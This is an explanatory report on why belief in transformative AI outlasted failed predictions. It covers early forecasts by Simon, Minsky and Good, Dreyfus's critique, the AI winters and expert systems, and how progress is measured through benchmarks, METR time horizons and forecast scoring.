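# Excitement about AI and the evidence of progress: why belief in transformative AI outlasted failed predictions

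## What counts as excitement about AI, and what counts as evidence of progress?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require thought in people, such as playing chess, proving theorems, translating or writing programs. Its researchers have forecast machines equal to people since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after that deadline, according to the Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Forecasters have also underestimated progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters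 (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting contests) had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts in the subject had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

A reader would conclude from the chess story alone that people expect too much of AI, and from the Olympiad story alone that they expect too little. Judging the whole record requires agreed terms and a little probability theory.

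Enthusiasm for AI has come in three waves. In 1956 a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and optimism ran high until the early 1970s, when disappointed government funders in the United States and Britain cut their support. During the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, and Japan's government funded an ambitious "fifth generation" computer project. The market for expert systems shrank sharply towards the end of the decade. The present wave began in 2012, when a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. ChatGPT spread the excitement to the general public at the end of 2022. Funding and public interest fell after each of the first two waves disappointed expectations, and people in the field call these slumps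 AI winters. Another is possible, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash among the possible causes.

### The terms

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, whose *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) also gives a definition that is easier to check. AI could meet this definition by doing, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. It could also do so by being capable of all the work of the scientists behind a new technology that transforms the world on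 that scale. A system could therefore be transformative and still fail at many things people do easily. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found that some writers apply the term more loosely, to changes on the scale of electricity, which is a much lower bar.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at human level or above. Surveys of researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but define it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and later admitted that they should perhaps have said what "most" meant. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined it more strictly as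 unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This report uses the stricter definition.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2047. They gave "full automation of labor", which sounds like nearly the same thing, an even chance by 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that people forecast different stages. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when the first machine will be built and the economist is predicting when the technology will spread through the economy.

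A timeline is a person's estimate, as a date or a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Hype means promises or expectations that exceed what the evidence at the time supports. By that definition, whether a forecast was hype depends on the evidence available when it was made, not on whether it came true.

### Measuring excitement and progress

Excitement about AI can be measured by press coverage, funding, share prices and predicted timelines, but each measure is flawed. A count of newspaper articles measures attention, so an article warning of disaster counts as much as one promising a cure for cancer. Funding is a more serious commitment than talk, but a company may spend because it fears a rival rather than because it expects much of the technology. Share prices reflect beliefs about AI, but also interest rates and guesses about who will collect the profits.

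Timelines come closest to measuring what people believe about AI itself. But Karnofsky suspected that the researchers who answer such surveys are unusually enthusiastic (a selection effect, or distortion from observing people who are not typical of the whole) and that most answer off the cuff. Timelines can also shift abruptly. The year by which respondents gave HLMI even odds of arriving moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but Grace and colleagues report that it moved by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023.

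The oldest measure of AI progress is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A model with a high score may still not be very useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. This is partly because developers sometimes tune their models to a benchmark in ways that do not carry over to real use. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, give this as one reason why AI's effects on society are hard to judge. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, makes the more basic objection that benchmark scores can rank two models but cannot show how many times better one is than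 the other, so they cannot show whether progress is speeding up.

The time horizon, an attempt at a common scale, is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled human needs. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, times professionals on a large set of tasks and runs the AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The measure's weakness is that the tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and an automatic check, and the people METR times start without background, like new employees. For these reasons, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's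 job.

Records of real work avoid artificial tasks, but users choose which tasks to hand over, and this can skew the results. OpenAI reported that its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were succeeding at more and more of its researchers' tasks. It also warned that some of the gain might come from changes in which tasks the researchers delegated, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

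Benchmarks can give a very different picture of AI's abilities from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used company data to estimate the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time inside AI firms. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, while lengths projected from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure is not a direct measurement, because Naam adjusted it upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Some gap was to be expected, since a specialist can finish in minutes what takes a newcomer hours, but the usual allowance for that is at most tenfold.

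Excitement and progress also reinforce each other. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors study METR's chart of time horizons, AI companies compete for places on it, and they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that the line will keep rising. If funding and time horizons rise together, the funding may be a response to progress or a cause of it.

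### What AI can do in December 2026

AI agents can now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person several working days. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the longest time horizons of public models are 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had reported about 110 minutes on an easier set. The models' judgement has not kept up with these gains. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in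 October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. AI is also speeding up its own development. After eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version, so outsiders cannot check much of this for themselves.

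### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether people are too excited about AI tend to run three questions together:

- Does excitement rise when progress rises, and fall when it stalls?
- Is the level of excitement right, given the evidence?
- Do dated predictions come true?

An invented case shows how a forecaster can change her confidence in the right direction but still be overconfident and wrong about dates. Vera follows a translation machine that examiners test once a year. It matches professional translators on 10% of texts in the first year, then on 20%, 15% and 30%. In those same years, she puts the chance that it will match them on every text within five years at 60%, 80%, 70% and 90%. Her confidence correctly rises and falls with the scores. But over her career she has given twenty such machines a 90% chance, and only six succeeded within five years, so her confidence is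 much too high. She also predicted that this machine would succeed in year nine, but it took until year twelve.

Her colleague Tom said 30% for each of the twenty, whatever the examiners found. Six in twenty is 30%, so his overall rate was right, though he learned nothing from the tests. Because he never named a date, no missed deadline could prove him wrong.

Similarly, METR's data support the claim that AI is improving fast better than they support any particular time horizon in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short.

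### Scoring a forecast and revising it

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Tom is calibrated, but Vera isn't. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because even when a perfectly calibrated person gives events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen.

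The Brier score puts a number on accuracy. Take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; with several forecasts, average the squares. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the Olympiad forecasts the sums are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955  
Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are very poor, though the experts' is slightly better. Over the twenty machines, Vera scores 0.57 and Tom scores 0.21. Tom wins with the lower score without considering any machine individually, so a forecaster with real insight should be able to beat him.

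Tom's 30% is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Most of the argument is about which reference class to choose. Karnofsky, arguing that a transformation of society by AI would not be unprecedented, counted two comparable upheavals in roughly the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the second of them within the last 300. Two in 100 centuries is a rate of 2% per century, while one in the last three centuries is a rate of 33%. Both rates come from the same history, and the arithmetic doesn't show which period resembles the present.

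A base rate is a place to start, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should shift it. The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false, so that 30% becomes 3 to 7:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a new translation machine has a 30% chance of matching professionals within five years, and it then passes a hard examination. If 60% of the machines that go on to match professionals in that time pass at this stage, and 20% of the others do, the ratio is 3. The odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, and the probability rises from 30% to 56%. If the makers had trained their machines on past papers, so that half of the eventual failures also passed, the ratio would be 1.2 and the same pass would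 raise the probability only to 34%.

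## What did early AI researchers promise, and what came of it?

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, with whom he was building some of the first AI programs, and Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Besides the chess forecast, it contained three others for the next ten years:

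- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

In 1958 Simon, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw repeated the forecasts about theorems and music, and wrote that existing programs needed only "moderate extrapolation" to fulfill them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected such statements, and his *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) also quotes some shorter-term promises that had already failed. In August 1957 Edwin Reifler, who worked on machine translation, expected that within about two years a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly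 any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

### The larger claims and their outcomes

Simon went further in 1960, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

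The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his forecasts, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original publications for Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted an "explosive development in science", driven by machines that design better machines, and guessed that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later in eight years. Unlike most of the other forecasters, Good stated his uncertainty and changed his mind in print, but even his 1970 range, which ended in 2004, was too early. He also estimated that the 1978 machine would cost about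 $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion, but AI companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars without building it.

Almost none of these forecasts came with a probability, so we can't calculate Brier scores for them, but we can still check whether each event happened on time and, if not, how late it was.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
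| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Came true 29 to 59 years late, depending on what counts as important |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics accept a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Still untrue |
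| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Still untrue |
| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass us within our lifetime | No fixed date | Untrue when Minsky died in 2016 |
| Good, 1962: machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | About 1997 | Missed, arguable now |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Still untrue |

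Scoring some of these forecasts takes judgment. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. A generous judge would count that as an important theorem, but a stricter one would wait until 2026, by which time AI systems had proved results whose importance nobody disputes. The music forecast is harder to score because Simon never said which critics had to agree. A lenient judge might give the psychology forecast partial credit, since many psychologists came to describe the mind as a processor of information, but they still state most of their theories in words. Minsky's 1967 forecast is the hardest to score today because AI can now do at least some of nearly every kind of intellectual work, and people disagree about whether that amounts to a substantial solution.

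### Why the forecasters were confident

In their 1955 proposal, the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop thought that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. The organisers were experts with a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and computers were already doing calculations that only highly skilled people had managed before. Understanding English turned out to be much harder than those calculations, but it was natural to suppose it would be easier because any child can do it.

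The first AI researchers made a similar mistake about chess. According to a history of the period quoted by Muehlhauser, they believed that the principles behind great chess were behind all intelligent behaviour. If so, a program that played chess at champion level would have been most of the way to general intelligence.

There were warning signs even then. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the early 1950s, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected human-level AI from such machines was assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues say this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right in 1955, and they mainly criticize the proposal for expressing too little doubt.

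### Two doubtful quotations

Writers usually quote Simon's 1960 sentence alone, as a prediction that machines would replace everyone by 1980. The surrounding passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which its lead is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. Simon expected people to keep many jobs on this principle even once machines could do everything, including manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI.

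In context, Simon did not predict that machines would do every job more cheaply than people, so this was not a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the strict sense. But he did predict that machines would be technically able to do any human work by 1980. Comparative advantage has no bearing on that forecast, which failed by a wide margin.

The other quotation is much more doubtful. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would reach genius level a few months later. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the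 article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach described the robot doing things he had never seen it do.

Darrach made errors that anyone can check, and they support the researchers. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

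Minsky may still have said something of the kind. He later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that view dates from 1981. Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were. Still, a disputed quotation in an article this careless should not count for or against anyone as a forecaster.

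### Were the optimists typical?

Most early publications on AI gave no dates. Muehlhauser points out that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it than those who expected a revolution. This selection effect makes the field as a whole look more optimistic than it may have been.

Some well-placed people were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, spoke on a panel with Shannon in 1961, and McCarthy and Minsky both tried to make him more hopeful. Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM machine could eventually read handwriting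 faster than a person, and Pierce asked whether he would live to see it.

People who knew chess also disbelieved Simon's forecast about the game. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a specialist who recalled laughing at it because he "knew too much about chess". Memories of having been right are weak evidence, though, and the specialist gave the wrong year for the speech.

A 1972 poll gives a better idea of ordinary opinion, though it came late. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that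 these scientists do not seem especially hopeful, and that almost three quarters of their predictions could still come true when it was written. The 50-year deadline has since passed, so about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic, while the other 42% may yet be right.

Simon and Minsky were bolder than most of their colleagues, but they were not alone, as more than a quarter of the poll's respondents expected human-level machines by 1992. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie said little about how the poll worked, and it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. By 1972 they had seen fifteen years of slow progress since Simon's address, so they may have been more hopeful in 1957.

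Researchers who did not predict that machine intelligence would arrive soon still took the prospect seriously. In 1972, ten of them, including McCarthy and Michie, met at Lake Como to discuss its social effects. They predicted various risks, but put off acting on them until the technology was more capable. Powell (2023) argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate. If she is right, researchers could have had motives for sounding cautious as well as bold.

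### Dreyfus's critique

Dreyfus, who came from outside the field, made the most thorough case against the optimists. According to Brey (2001), his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the AI research that Newell and Simon led there. Dreyfus's report compared them to alchemists.

Dreyfus began with a pattern. In four areas of AI he found early success followed by unexpected difficulty:

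- **Games.** Programs could play legal chess, but in October 1960 the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.
- **Problem solving.** A program had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic text, but in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved.
- **Translation.** Five government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years, and programs still could not use context to choose between a word's meanings.
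- **Pattern recognition.** Programs could read hand-printed letters, but programmers had to tell most of them which features to look for.

Dreyfus then tried to explain the pattern by comparing programs with people. A chess player can notice an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, because a background awareness of the rest of the board makes that area look interesting. Dreyfus called this awareness fringe consciousness. The player starts working through possible moves only after noticing the rook. Programs of the time could only work through moves, and chess has far too many to check them all.

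People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon did this for their planning program by sorting its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before it ran. The program began by working only with the essential ones, so it seemed to have the same ability. Dreyfus thought the sorting was the part that required intelligence.

The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. People settle a sentence's meaning only as far as the situation requires and leave the rest vague. The best example comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in machine translation. A child has been looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know the pen is a playpen, because a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, since it would need an endless supply of such facts.

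Dreyfus thought researchers expected the difficulties to pass because they assumed that all thinking consists of simple, separate steps. If it does, a computer can in principle follow the same steps, and researchers only have to find them. But the evidence for this assumption was poor. When Newell and Simon compared a program's steps with what a person said aloud while solving the same problem, they found five mismatches. They treated these as details to fix, but Dreyfus thought they counted against the theory.

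He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics and chemistry of a brain. But this would not show that people think in separate steps, any more than calculating the path of a falling stone shows that the stone does arithmetic. Such a simulation was also impractical, because nobody knew the equations or could have solved them in a reasonable time.

He next argued that some limits would remain however good the programming became. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, jockey and past results, but a recent quarrel between the jockey and the owner could decide the race. A program could never finish checking every fact that might matter, and if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss one that did. A second program could choose the relevant facts, but it would need its own way of identifying them, and so on without end.

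Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well at rote association and simple formal systems such as logic and draughts. He expected them to make only limited progress with chess, and none with ordinary language or loosely defined problems. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", and that anything more would need machines of an entirely different sort. In the meantime, he wanted people and computers to work together. A chess player, for instance, could choose the promising area of the board while a machine calculated the moves.

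### The field's answer

Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's report vigorously, and the longest reply came from Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In a scornful draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus had treated as one: that AI has some limit in principle, that research had stalled, and that the limit was close. Papert argued that researchers learn nothing from the existence of a limit unless someone can show where it is.

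He also thought Dreyfus was holding machines to a standard that people do not meet, since plenty of human gamblers would not hear about the jockey's quarrel. And Dreyfus never considered the size of computers. Even if the tasks were too much for the machines of the 1950s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them.

Papert also defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of implying, in a 1962 article, that the chess forecast had nearly come true. According to Papert, the article was about rules that helped human players find winning combinations, and only four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account of how mediocre chess programs were.

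Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert responded by arranging for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His reply was fair to a point, and a program that could beat him was still far from beating the world champion. But the game showed that progress in chess had not stopped, and Dreyfus had used the apparent standstill as evidence that the boundary was near.

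### Who was right?

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he thought it was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, "for roughly the right reasons", and that AI researchers had barely answered it and had often misrepresented it. He guesses that he would have found it convincing at the time, but cannot be sure. Armstrong and colleagues also found it remarkably far-sighted. They think it would have been reasonable in 1965 to doubt an outsider who contradicted the experts, but that researchers should at least have allowed for the possibility that he was right.

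Both also criticize Dreyfus. Muehlhauser notes that he often used the phrase "digital computer" carelessly, to mean a computer running the kind of program then in fashion. Armstrong and colleagues say that he made his predictions too extreme, and by 2014 they could already point to digital computers that beat everyone at chess and produced understandable translations. In *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) found that neural networks outperformed people in all four of Dreyfus's areas except problem solving. That exception has since weakened, as AI has achieved gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad and proved new theorems.

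Dreyfus was closer to right about the kind of processing AI needed than about the hardware. He quoted with approval Shannon's idea of a computer that would work with patterns and vague similarities, and in which no single component had a simple job. This is a fair description of a neural network, but today's neural networks run on digital computers, so Papert's point about capacity has held up. Papert was a better guide than Dreyfus to the following sixty years, but not to the following decade. He flatly denied that AI was stagnating, yet the histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was.

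Dreyfus's success doesn't show that early sceptics in general were wise, because people remember him partly for how much of what he wrote held up. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book arguing, among other things, that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser found the book so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters.

### How much overoptimism remains

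We can exclude the *Life* quotation, Simon's 1960 sentence, the music forecast that nobody can score, and Minsky's remark about what "may" happen in a lifetime. That leaves eight dated forecasts: the other three from 1957, Good's two, Minsky's from 1967, and the short-range promises by Reifler and Gelernter. All eight missed their deadlines, most of them by decades. If each had had an even chance of coming true, independent of the others, the probability of eight misses would have been 1 in 256.

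That figure overstates the case. The forecasts were not independent, because they all rested on the belief that the methods of the day could produce intelligence. They are also not a random sample, because Dreyfus collected some of them while looking for failed promises. They cannot show how well calibrated the field was as a whole, and the 1972 poll suggests that many researchers were more careful than its most famous members.

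Simon, Newell, Minsky and Good expressed their overoptimism in their own publications, so the evidence for it does not depend on bad journalism or on sentences taken out of context. A careful listener could still have resisted it. Muehlhauser thinks he might have been persuaded after fewer than 15 hours of study spent mostly with the optimists, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. After about 1973, when the first AI winter was beginning, few experts still spoke of human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems with narrow commercial uses.

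## Have money and attention followed technical progress?

John Pierce, the sceptical research director at Bell Labs, later chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), whose 1966 report nearly ended American spending on machine translation. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency sponsored the committee. It found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, that the government had no shortage of translators, and that nobody could foresee when a useful system would arrive. It recommended funding linguistics research and tools to help human translators.

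This cut followed the evidence, since the committee had compared the machines' output and price with those of people. But it applied to only one use of AI. During the 1960s, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world's funders combined, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford.

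In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed attempts to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step faces a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve, so a method that works on a toy problem may be useless on a real one. British funding for AI then shrank, especially at Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. Haigh writes that the council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing Michie's money, which would mean it had decided on the cut before it saw Lighthill's evidence.

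American funding tightened in the same year for a different reason. After Vietnam, members of Congress worried that the armed forces had too much influence over universities, and they barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Most histories call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. Haigh thinks this describes only a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s.

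Neither figure measures funding, and joining a society is cheap. Some of the rise in membership may simply reflect the growth of computing courses, as American bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 2,388 to 15,121 in the decade to 1981. Still, Haigh's figures show interest rising, whereas in an AI winter it should fall.

It rose while the field's central goal was coming to look more distant. Researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to planning, learning and game playing, and found that many of the key problems belonged to a class with no known method that is fast in every case. Impressive demonstrations continued, but they could mislead. In 1971 Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and textbooks reprinted its conversation for decades. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the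 dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The AI boom of the 1980s began with useful programs called expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the specialist's knowledge as rules and tested them on cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built an expert system called Mycin to diagnose blood infections, then removed the medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning, so that others could add rules for a different subject.

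The best commercial evidence came from XCON, a program that turned customers' orders for DEC computers into manufacturing plans. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

Companies were buying narrow tools, and vendors often presented expert systems as a less controversial alternative to artificial intelligence. Governments funded more ambitious projects. In 1982 Japan began its ten-year Fifth Generation project to build computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes.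 In 1983 DARPA, formerly ARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles.

The project closest to general intelligence was Cyc, which also began in the early 1980s. Its leader, Doug Lenat, planned to enter an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge by hand, and then have the program learn the rest by reading. He estimated that entering the knowledge would take 2,000 person-years.

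XCON's savings justified some private investment, but not DARPA's assumption that existing methods for vision and language would work on a large scale once computers became faster. Fear of Japan explains much of DARPA's spending.

Some AI researchers worried about excessive expectations while money was still coming into the field. At the annual American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a "deep unease" about those expectations. He outlined a worst case for the next five years in which autonomous vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every startup collapsed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this an "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without the commercial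 success its planners had hoped for.

Expert systems failed as a business mainly because they cost so much to keep running. DEC's XCON had shown that an expert system could work, but by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its own systems, and few customers could afford to repeat its success. Expert systems were meant to replace scarce experts, but companies had to hire more experts to maintain them. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which also moved from bold academic idea to startup companies at about the same time. Companies could use those databases without a staff of AI specialists, and Oracle grew rich selling them.

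### Counting mentions of AI

References to AI in books rose sharply in the 1980s and fell through the 1990s. By 2010 they were less than a third as common as at their peak and still falling. Two years later, a neural network won the image-recognition contest that started the current wave of AI.

Technical work continued during the slump. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and researchers kept developing neural networks under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Counting uses of the term "artificial intelligence" misses this work, much as McDermott had feared. AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

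For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz collected the paragraphs about AI from *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to rate how optimistic each paragraph was and to mark particular hopes and fears. Coverage of AI rose sharply from 2009, and it was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout the period. Worries about losing control of AI and about its effect on jobs became more common in the later years.

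Newspaper interest therefore began to rise about three years before the 2012 breakthrough. Reporters had other reasons to write about AI in those years, including Google's self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The book and newspaper counts conflict for 2010, perhaps because books take longer to write.

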